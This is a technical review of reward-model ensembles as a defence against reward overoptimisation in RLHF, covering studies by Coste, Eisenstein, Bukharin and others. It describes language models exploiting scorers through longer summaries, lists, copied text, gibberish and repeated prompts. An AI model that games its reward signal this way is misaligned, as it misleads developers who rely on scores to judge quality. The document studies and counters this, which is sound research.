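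Choosing the multiplier still requires a measure of true quality. Ghasemipour and colleagues advise starting with strong pessimism on a new dataset and then testing whether less works better. In their experiments, they could use a simulator to find out. For language models, the developer needs an anchor, meaning evidence from outside the ensemble such as human ratings, unit tests or a proof checker. The ratings should cover responses produced by optimisation at each candidate setting, because a multiplier large enough to cover the errors on ordinary responses may be far too small for optimised ones.

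## Building members that make different mistakes

Taking the most pessimistic score can correct an error only if at least one member doesn't make it, so the method's value depends on how differently the members err. Developers can make the errors differ in several ways, and the more effective ones tend to require more resources.

| What differs | What the members still share | Cost of five members |
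|---|---|---|
| Scoring heads | The network and its features | One network, one pass per response |
| Low-rank adapters | The pretrained weights | Little more memory than one network, five passes |
| Fine-tuning seeds | The pretrained weights and the comparisons | Five networks, five fine-tunings |
| Data splits | The pretrained weights and the raters' habits | Five networks, each with fewer comparisons |
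| Pretraining seeds | The design, the source of text and the comparisons | Five pretrainings on top |
| Model families | Much of the web text, often the comparisons | Five networks, with scores on different scales |
| Kinds of evidence | The developer's idea of quality | New labels, tests or tools |

Using several model families can be cheaper than pretraining five networks, because a developer can download models that other organisations have pretrained.

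### Heads and adapters on one network

A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a few thousand numbers, called features. Its last layer, the head, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the members share everything except the head, member $j$ gives the score

$$s_j(y) = w_j \cdot h(y)$$

where $h(y)$ holds the features and $w_j$ the weights of head $j$. If the network gives a bad response the same features as a good one, every head scores the two alike.

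The training rule determines what the heads can disagree about. Each preference pair changes $w_j$ by a multiple of $h(y^+) - h(y^-)$, the difference in features between the preferred response and the other one. If the network stays fixed, training therefore changes the weights only along directions in which the training pairs differ. The loss curves upwards along those directions (given noisy labels), so heads that train long enough reach the same weights there from any starting point. Each head keeps its random starting values along the remaining directions. The heads can therefore disagree about responses with unfamiliar features, which is useful, but they will agree about a familiar feature that the data wrongly favour, such as length. This argument is weaker when the network is trained along with the heads, though every head still uses the same features.

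*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on one network with three separate reward models, taking the minimum score in both cases. The reward models and the language model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. During reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The three heads prevented most of that fall and reached gold scores similar to those of the separate models, with less memory and training time. However, the separate models all came from the same pretrained network, OPT, so the result shows only that heads can match an ensemble that already has little diversity. The gold model also belongs to the OPT family and may share some of the reward models' mistakes.

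Sharing one model among the members can greatly reduce the computing resources needed. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models with about 2 billion parameters each take up roughly 90 gigabytes. The paper's lighter alternative is to train one model part of the way, attach nine more heads and get ten scores from a single pass.

Low-rank adapters sit between heads and full models. For a pretrained weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, member $j$ uses

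$$W + B_j A_j$$

where $B_j$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A_j$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. $W$ stays frozen. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, an adapter has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Adapters change how the network processes a response, so members can compute different features, which separate heads on a shared network can't do. The saving is in memory and not in scoring time, since each adapter needs its own pass through the network. The members also inherit whatever the pretrained network fails to distinguish, unless a small change to its weights can repair it. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on adapter ensembles has covered only members with the same pretraining.

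### Separate fine-tunings of one pretrained model

Fine-tuning the whole network several times lets every layer differ between members. The random seed sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training data, but all the runs start from the same pretrained weights. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether these members disagree on the inputs they get wrong. They also varied the data by randomly giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons.

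They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. Choosing well could save a lot of labor, since 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take more than four years of full-time work. From each random batch of 16 pairs of summaries, the method picked the pair expected to be most informative, up to 4,096 pairs in total. Picking the pair the members disagreed about most did no better than picking at random. Neither did picking the pair a single model was least sure about, or following the preferences of a randomly chosen member.

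Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment to find the reason. They trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They drew labels from those predictions and used them to train the ensemble on a subset of the comparisons. They then ranked the pairs by the ensemble's disagreement and by its actual error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. Splitting the data made no statistically significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so its probabilities were roughly right overall, but its disagreement was a weak indicator of which ones were wrong.

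Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several smaller models instead. They tested only summarization, and Ahmed and colleagues think more open-ended tasks might have given better results. Gleave and Irving guessed from the trend that thousands of members might be enough, but that many full-sized reward models would hardly be practical.

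Training members on completely separate data should make them differ more than random reweighting does. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, gave each of five members its own share of the prompts, from a total of 89,625 comparisons. Each member therefore learns from less data, about 17,900 comparisons if the shares are equal. If the best achievable gold score grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons, as in the experiments described in the opening section, each member's peak gold score would be about 7% lower than with all the data.

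Training members on separate data helps with mistakes that come from a few odd comparisons, but not with a bias that runs through all the comparisons, such as a preference for confident answers, because every member learns it. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate data, then used one to train a language model and the other to check the result. The two scores drifted apart as the language model moved away from its starting point, which shows that the second reward model detected some of the exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the gap may understate the exploitation because both reward models had the same pretraining.

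### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running several reward models on every response is expensive. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' weights after training and using only the resulting model. If $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ are the weights of $M$ fine-tuned reward models, the new weights are

$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \phi_i$$

Averaging the weights works here because fine-tuning from the same pretrained model keeps them close together. Averaging two arbitrary networks usually gives a useless one. On test data, the averaged models were at least as accurate as the originals were on average. To make the models differ, Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) between runs, and started the runs from different checkpoints of an earlier training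 stage.

For small differences in weights, the averaged model's score is close to the mean of the separate scores:

$$r_{\phi_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) + (\phi_i - \bar\phi)\cdot \nabla_\phi r_{\bar\phi}(x,y)$$

The differences $\phi_i - \bar\phi$ sum to zero, so the last term vanishes when we average over the members. Weight averaging can therefore substitute for the mean and takes less compute. It can't replace the minimum or a variance penalty, because it leaves only one score and both require several.

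In summarisation experiments, a language model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a model standing in for human judges. Averaging six models instead of two, and then ten, raised quality and delayed its eventual collapse. Ramé and colleagues also report that averaging the weights has an advantage over averaging the scores. When some training labels are wrong, each run memorises them in its own way, and averaging the weights weakens what the runs don't have in common. The same reasoning suggests that averaging will preserve any mistake all the runs learned.

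Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create variety inside a single reward model. They copy parts of its layers into eight experts. One expert is always active, and a router picks two, four or six of the others for each token, so the copies specialise during training. The experts are then merged into an ordinary network by a weighted average that gives the always-active expert a weight of 0.75. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions with four or six routed experts generally got higher gold scores than an ensemble of four seeds or an average of three models' weights, but the gold score still fell after its peak.

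The gold model learned from the same comparisons, and the basic reward models were poor. On pairs that people had judged for helpfulness, the ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, worse than chance. The method reached 57.6%, a clear improvement, but this is weak evidence of how much the method would improve a competent reward model.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

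Weight averaging needs a shared pretrained model, so it can't be combined with Gleave and Irving's proposed remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues tried that remedy by pretraining Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

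Two of the tasks used human preferences: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR benchmark) and giving helpful answers in a dialogue. For the third, summarising news without adding false claims, the reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task and model size. But when two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. A developer looking only at held-out accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer a varied ensemble.

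When a large reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.68 points when measured by models with different pretraining. Changing the pretraining therefore exposed an overestimate of 0.53 points, more than twice the 0.25 points exposed by changing only the fine-tuning seed. These figures don't include any overestimate that all 25 models shared.

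Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, each member was pretrained with a different seed. In others, the members shared one pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The table gives best-of-n results at the largest model size, with 64 draws for summaries and 32 for dialogue. A win means that an 11-billion-parameter T5 reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the starting model.

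| Ensemble and rule | TL;DR wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, and those whose members were pretrained with different seeds did best. On summaries, even the minimum over pretraining seeds beat the mean over fine-tuning seeds, so the choice of members mattered more than the choice of rule. The minimum did worse than the mean overall, and came out slightly ahead only with the smallest models on TL;DR, at 72.7% against 72.1% for pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that variance may be a bigger problem for small models, which would fit the earlier reasoning about a single member that disagrees with the rest.

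Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the reward models. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger T5 model's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean over fine-tuning seeds, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean over pretraining seeds. But with the smallest models on TL;DR, lowering the penalty to 0.01 led to overoptimisation with every kind of ensemble.

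Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times, so the choice may be between one large model and several smaller ones. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, since five models of 770 million parameters are together somewhat larger than one of 3 billion. On TL;DR with best-of-n, the five smaller models won 85.0% of comparisons and the large one won 85.3%. Under reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty, the smaller models did better, scoring 2.04 against 1.73. On dialogue, however, the smaller models did slightly better with best-of-n, and the two options were about equal under reinforcement learning with a weak penalty. An ensemble of smaller models therefore looks most attractive when a developer expects heavy optimisation.

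### Mistakes that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits in the trained language models' writing that no ensemble had prevented. For these checks they used reward models with 770 million parameters and averaged over five pretraining seeds.

In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members, each used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text copied from the post, although the preference data only slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying. In the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

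All members rewarded the longer Reddit summaries and the vaguer news summaries, so a pessimistic rule would have done little to discourage them. The evidence on lists is less conclusive. The ensemble took the mean, which three members that score lists highly can dominate, and the other two did not push the language model to 50% lists when used alone. Taking the minimum might have limited the lists if those two members scored them low, but they may instead have led the language model to a different exploit first.

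Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that the members extrapolate in the same way. Ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training matter, but far from the training data they can all make the same confident mistakes. Suppose five members have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra 100 words. All five values fit the training data, in which lengths vary little. After 1,000 extra words, the scores have risen by 8 to 12 points. The disagreement is ten times as large as it was after 100 extra words, but the minimum has still risen by 8 points, and it will keep rising as the response gets longer.

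Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean doesn't stop this either, since the combined score still rises by 0.86 points per 100 words. A variance penalty would eventually stop it, because the variance grows with the square of the length. If $L$ is the number of extra words in hundreds and the coefficient is 0.5, the combined score is $L - 0.01L^2$, which peaks at 5,000 extra words. To stop the growth at a sensible length, the members would have to disagree about whether extra length is good. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore suggest methods that measure how far a response lies from the training data, instead of inferring it from disagreement.

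### Other model families and other evidence

Reward models that differ only in pretraining seed share a network design and preference data, whereas scorers from different organisations can differ in both. Eisenstein and colleagues gave some idea of the benefit by using a second evaluator, PaLM 2, a larger Google model that had not been trained on the preference data. Its comparisons also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but they showed further reinforcement learning making responses worse in more cases than the T5 evaluator's scores did. The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it overrated some of the same responses. PaLM 2 differed from the T5 evaluator in family, size and training, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

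Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for the weaknesses of three leading reward models. They trained a language model to write responses that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. When the target's score $R_1$ exceeded its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker received

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

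where $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. Below that average, it received a much lower reward.

The attacks found a different weakness in each target. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. An attack on one model rarely worked on another, but this is weaker evidence for mixing model families than it appears, because the attacker was rewarded for finding responses that a second model scored low. Llama-Nemotron 70B was the second model in the attacks on the other two, so those attacks were expected to fail on it. A search for responses that fooled all three would have been a fairer test. The later section on shared mistakes covers how far models from different companies err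 together.

Models from the same family may make similar mistakes. Human judges confirmed that 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B had made the reward model prefer the worse response. As judges, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. For the other two targets, Llama 405B confirmed 99% and 82%, at least as many as DeepSeek-R1 did. This suggests that Llama 405B misses some of the same errors as Llama-Nemotron 70B, which is built on a smaller Llama model, though one such case doesn't prove it. A developer choosing members should at least check which pretrained model each one comes from, since products with different names may be built on the same one.

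Scorers trained on different kinds of evidence can err in opposite directions. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on human preferences made summaries too long, while those trained on factual labels made them too short. A summary that exploits the preference scorer by adding material risks a lower factual score, and one that says almost nothing should get a low preference score. They didn't test this combination, and the two scorers measure different requirements, so their disagreement doesn't measure error. Still, changing only the pretraining seed is unlikely to produce this kind of opposition. For code or mathematics, unit tests and proof checkers differ even more from preference-trained reward models because they don't learn from preferences at all.

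### Training on responses that split the ensemble

Bukharin and colleagues also used their attacks to repair reward models. They kept the responses that the target scored above average and that caused unusually large disagreement. They paired each with an ordinary response that the target had also scored above average, and labeled the ordinary response as preferred without any human check. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

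With 8-billion-parameter reward models, reinforcement learning could then continue for two to three times as many steps before the language model stopped improving on its starting point. In the synthetic tests with a gold model, the repaired reward model matched or beat ensembles that used the mean or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main gain was in stability. The whole process took 672 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made results worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another.

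Their measurements also explain why penalising disagreement can work poorly. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses, so penalising disagreement there mostly added noise. It was −0.70 among the attack responses, where disagreement was much larger. This suggests using disagreement to flag extreme cases instead of subtracting a penalty from every score.

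The repair trains the target model to correct errors that the second model did not make, so the two should agree more afterwards. The attacker is not rewarded for producing responses that both models overrate, which Bukharin and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. If no human checks the attack responses and some are actually good, the new model learns to reject them.

Formenti and colleagues search for pairs of responses on which their five scorers disagree, and leave the labelling to people. The scorers are preference models, which read two responses together and estimate the probability that the first is better. One language model writes a response, and a second reads it and writes an alternative intended to make the scorers disagree as much as possible. The first model learns to write responses that make this difficult. They argue that without such an opponent, the second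 model could learn tricks that work only against one fixed style of response.

Disagreement among the scorers predicted error moderately well. On comparisons they had not trained on, the ensemble's average verdict matched a language-model judge's 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Training the two language models raised the share of generated comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict from 4.4% to 9.6%.

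The search is still not an efficient way to use human labels. Among the trained pair's highly disputed comparisons, 29.7% were wrong, compared with about 44% of the untrained pair's. Even across all its comparisons, the untrained pair had an error rate of 34.3%. A developer who can generate text cheaply but pays for each label would therefore have found more errors per label by sampling from the untrained models and labelling the most disputed comparisons. About half of the trained pair's errors also fell below the threshold for high disagreement, so labelling only the disputed comparisons would have missed them. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors makes the scorers harder to exploit.

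## Selecting and training against the combined score

Once a developer has chosen the ensemble's members and combining rule, they can use best-of-n or reinforcement learning to search for responses that the ensemble scores highly. Coste and colleagues ran the first study of whether a pessimistic rule prevents overoptimisation in language models, and their results were encouraging. Later studies with human labels and larger models had less favourable results.

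### Five small reward models and a gold model

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same labels. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the head and the order of the data.

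The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL distance of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. Selecting by the minimum or the variance penalty never caused the gold score to fall. Selecting by the mean also avoided overoptimisation with clean labels, but not when a quarter of the labels were flipped. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

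The clean-label result is a weak test of pessimism. Coste and colleagues report in their appendix that overoptimisation was hard to observe at this search depth without flipped labels, even with single reward models. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a percentage gain depends on where zero falls on the gold score's scale. Win rates avoid this problem. The table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's final response higher than a single reward model's, with 25% of labels flipped.

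| Reward model size | Search | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from using several models, and pessimism added 1.5 to 3.6 points. With the 44-million-parameter models, the mean and the minimum nearly tied, with win rates of 57.8% and 58.3%. Pessimism mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the mean of the smallest models was barely better than a single model.

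By themselves, the pessimistic rules only reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Coste and colleagues also extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps and found that the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

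Disagreement among the members during training may explain why the mean did worse. With flipped labels, training on the mean multiplied the variance among the members' scores by about 2.5, so the language model was moving towards responses that only some members scored highly. With a variance penalty of 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%. The penalty is designed to limit variance, so this shows that it worked as intended but not that the responses were good.

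When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model trained on a single reward model answered Seattle–Tacoma, then repeated that it was a major hub until it ran out of space. The pessimistic ensembles produced tidier answers, which Coste and colleagues describe as strong. But these answers put the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and about 70 miles away, depending on the rule and the search method, so at least three of the four are wrong. Small reward models can't check distances, and all five members of the ensemble probably missed such errors. An evaluation based on the gold score will also miss them unless the gold model has learned the relevant facts.

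### Human labels and larger models

Eisenstein and colleagues studied the same question at about the same time and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. They list three differences from Coste and colleagues' study: they used human preference labels, compared ensembles with shared and separate pretraining, and looked for specific exploits in the trained models' writing.

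The difference in labels may matter most. In Coste and colleagues' data, the labels match the gold model's ranking 75% of the time after random flips, whatever the two responses look like. With enough data, a reward model would still learn the right order. Random flips add noise, but unlike the consistent biases of human raters, they don't lead every ensemble member to reward the same bad feature. A gold-model experiment with random flips therefore contains mostly errors that an ensemble can correct.

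Coste and colleagues also tested best-of-n much harder than Eisenstein and colleagues, who stopped at 32 or 64 draws, about 2.5 or 3.2 nats. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate language model roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues mostly used scores recorded during training. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a half-trained model at a given KL distance may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available there. Such a model can make the reward look safer than it is. Coste and colleagues' 10,000-step run partly answers this objection, but only for their own labels.

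*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returned to a gold model but used larger networks. It trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The ensembles had four members and used either the minimum or the variance penalty. The language model still overoptimised with both methods. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate method, so the ensembles appear to have run without one, and Coste and colleagues had already found that pessimism was not enough without a KL penalty. The result therefore confirms a known limit at a larger scale and doesn't contradict the earlier success with a small KL penalty.

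Dai and colleagues blame responses that lie outside the reward model's training data. They trained each reward model to predict the next token of that data as well as the score, and called a token unsupported if it was essentially impossible at that point according to the data. They then paired responses from training with responses from the starting model. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of the pairs whose responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% of the other pairs. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

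Their remedy is to assign unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning and leave all other values alone. In their experiments, the gold score then kept rising and ended above every other method's. Unlike an ensemble, this approach can catch a mistake on unfamiliar tokens even if every reward model would make it, but it can't catch a mistake learned from the data, such as a preference for lists, because lists consist of familiar tokens.

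### When the minimum beats the mean

Coste and colleagues found the minimum at least as good as the mean, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse. A calculation with invented errors shows how both could be right.

Let five members score each response, and let each score equal the true quality plus an error with variance 1. Suppose first that the errors are normal and that any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each error then consists of a part common to all members, with variance 0.5, and an individual part with variance 0.5. Averaging divides only the individual part by five, so the variance of the mean's error is

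$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{5} = 0.60$$

The minimum of five independent standard normal values has a variance of 0.447, which gives

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.447 = 0.72$$

The minimum is also about 0.82 lower on average, but this shift is the same for every response, so it doesn't change their order. Only the random part of the error affects selection, and the mean has less of it. If true quality also has variance 1, choosing the best of 50 responses gains about 1.59 points of true quality with a single member, 1.71 with the minimum and 1.78 with the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results at the largest model size rank the three methods in the same order.

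Now suppose that members occasionally overrate a response by a large amount. Let the probability that a member's error exceeds $t$ be $t^{-2}$ for large $t$, and let the members err independently. An error above 10 then occurs once in 100 responses and an error above 100 once in 10,000. For the mean of five to exceed $t$, usually one member has to exceed $5t$ on its own, and there are five members that could do so:

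$$P(\text{mean error} > t) \approx 5\,(5t)^{-2} = \frac{1}{5t^2}$$

The minimum exceeds $t$ only if all five members do:

$$P(\text{minimum error} > t) = (t^{-2})^5 = t^{-10}$$

Setting these probabilities to one in 10,000 or one in a million gives the size of the error to expect in a search over 10,000 or a million candidates, respectively.

| Error exceeded once in | One member | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
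|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 responses | 100 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 responses | 1,000 | 447 | 4.0 |

Averaging the scores roughly halves the worst error, while taking the minimum almost removes it. The minimum's advantage also grows as the search covers more responses. With a hundred times as many responses, the worst error becomes ten times as large for the mean but only 1.6 times as large for the minimum.

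Taking the minimum also produces more underestimates. If members underrate responses as often as they overrate them, about 5% of responses have at least one member whose score is more than 10 points too low, and selecting by the minimum discards them. This matters little in best-of-n with thousands of draws, because other good responses remain. It matters more when only a few responses are good, or when the same member keeps underrating the same kind of response.

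Neither rule changes errors that all members share, and these errors can dominate even when they are rare. Suppose they are a hundred times rarer than individual errors of the same size, so that a shared error exceeds $t$ with probability $0.01\,t^{-2}$. Once in 10,000 responses, the shared error then exceeds 10, which is four times the 2.5 that remains from individual errors after taking the minimum. Adding members would reduce the 2.5 further but would not change the 10.

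The choice between mean and minimum depends on how often single ensemble members make large mistakes and how many responses the search covers. With 64 draws and competent reward models, the mean is the better starting point. Coste and colleagues used flipped labels and 12,500 draws, which plausibly put them closer to the case that favors the minimum, but their near-tie in win rates suggests that the errors were much milder than in the table.

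### Taking the minimum of language models

A developer can also apply the minimum without training a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs. For a member $\pi_\ell$ that started from $\pi_0$, a response's score is

$$r_\ell(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\lambda$ plays the part of the KL penalty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes a method called PEPO, which splits the preference data into separate parts, trains one member on each and takes the minimum of their scores. Leave aside the centring described earlier. For a combined score $c$, the best language model is again proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{c/\lambda}$, and inserting the minimum gives

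$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \min_\ell \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \min_\ell \pi_\ell(y \mid x)$$

So the method takes the lowest probability that any member gives to a response, then rescales these values to sum to one. With two members and three possible responses, it works like this:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
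| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rescaled | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Averaging the members would give P a probability of 0.35, almost as much as Q. Taking the minimum favours Q, to which both members assign a reasonably high probability.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum the minimum over all of them, but the method can still sample from this distribution. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's own probability. When member 1 proposes the responses, the method accepts P one time in six and always accepts Q or R. Overall, it accepts half of the proposals in this example. The acceptance rate equals the sum of the minimums, so it falls as the members diverge.

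The paper proves a guarantee for the case where one can list all prompts and responses. Apart from logarithmic factors and powers of the reward range $R$, the loss relative to any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R}\, |\mathcal X|\, |\mathcal A|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the responses that $\pi^*$ would give. If $\pi^*$ always gives one response and that response makes up 1% of the data, $C^*$ is 100. As with Jin and colleagues' result for offline reinforcement learning, the data need to cover good responses and can neglect bad ones. Earlier methods of this kind needed to know how likely each response was under the process that produced the data, which developers rarely know if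 the responses come from another company's model.

The proof relies on the separate data. For any one comparison, the chance that all $L$ members overestimate how often a response wins is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. To cover all comparisons at once, the theorem requires

$$L \ge \frac{7}{2} \log\frac{|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}$$

For one prompt, 20 responses and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's guarantee requires 32 ensemble members. For responses of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it requires more than 74,000. The experiments use two to four members, too few for the guarantee to apply. The theorem also assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward, apart from random variation. If raters consistently reward confident falsehoods, those falsehoods count as good answers under the theorem.

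PEPO nonetheless did well in experiments. The paper measures each method's win rate, which is how often a Llama model with 70 billion parameters preferred its answers to the starting model's on 805 prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the starting model, PEPO won 76.1%, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's win rate rose and levelled off. These percentages are all somewhat inflated, because each comes from a method's best pass, chosen on the same prompts.

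Three members worked well for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more lowered the win rate for the 7-billion-parameter models because each member then learned from less data. The paper recommends the smallest number that still makes the score pessimistic. In a toy problem with 20 possible answers, three members again worked best, even though the theorem would require 32.

Strict pessimism was impractical. As training continued, the acceptance rate for whole responses fell towards zero. The sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts, and one evaluation took roughly 80 hours. The large experiments therefore apply the minimum to each token during generation, which needs no rejection. Another version replaces the minimum with the mean probability minus $\eta$ standard deviations. Its guarantee requires $\eta = \sqrt{L-1}$, or 1.41 for three members, but 0.1 worked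 better in practice. That version accepted about 80% of proposals and cut the evaluation to about 4 hours. At 0.1 standard deviations it is close to a plain average, so part of PEPO's advantage may come from combining several models rather than from pessimism.

### Does pessimism make later hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of $\lambda$, where a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward from three smaller Qwen3 models, and measured accuracy as the share of correct final answers. To measure hacking, they summed how far the reward had outgrown the accuracy over the course of training.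 The total was 31.1 for $\lambda = 0.31$, 43.0 for $\lambda = 1.0$ and 145.8 for $\lambda = 2.38$.

The reward in the second stage was the plain mean of the three reward models' scores, so these numbers don't test pessimistic scoring. Sahoo and colleagues recorded how much the reward models disagreed, but did not subtract the disagreement from the reward or take the minimum score. Instead, they varied how cautious the language model's earlier training was. They describe the language model as finding responses that fool some of the reward models but not all, which is the situation where a minimum should help.

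The evidence for the narrower claim about cautious starting points is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a significance level below 0.05, but three points can't support that, because three values have six possible orders and a perfectly increasing one arises by chance one time in six. They also made the KL penalty in the second stage proportional to $\lambda$, so the three runs differed in two ways.

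The hacking measure has a more serious problem. It divides the reward and the accuracy by their values at the start of the second stage, plus a constant of about 0.0000001 to avoid dividing by zero. The gap for the least cautious version fell as low as −3 million, a size that would result if a run's recorded accuracy rose from zero at the start to 36% later. A negative gap means that accuracy grew more than the reward on this scale, which is the opposite of hacking, although Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the reward overstating performance. Their total counts only the positive gaps. The ranking of the three versions may therefore reflect how accurate each happened to be in its first measurement.

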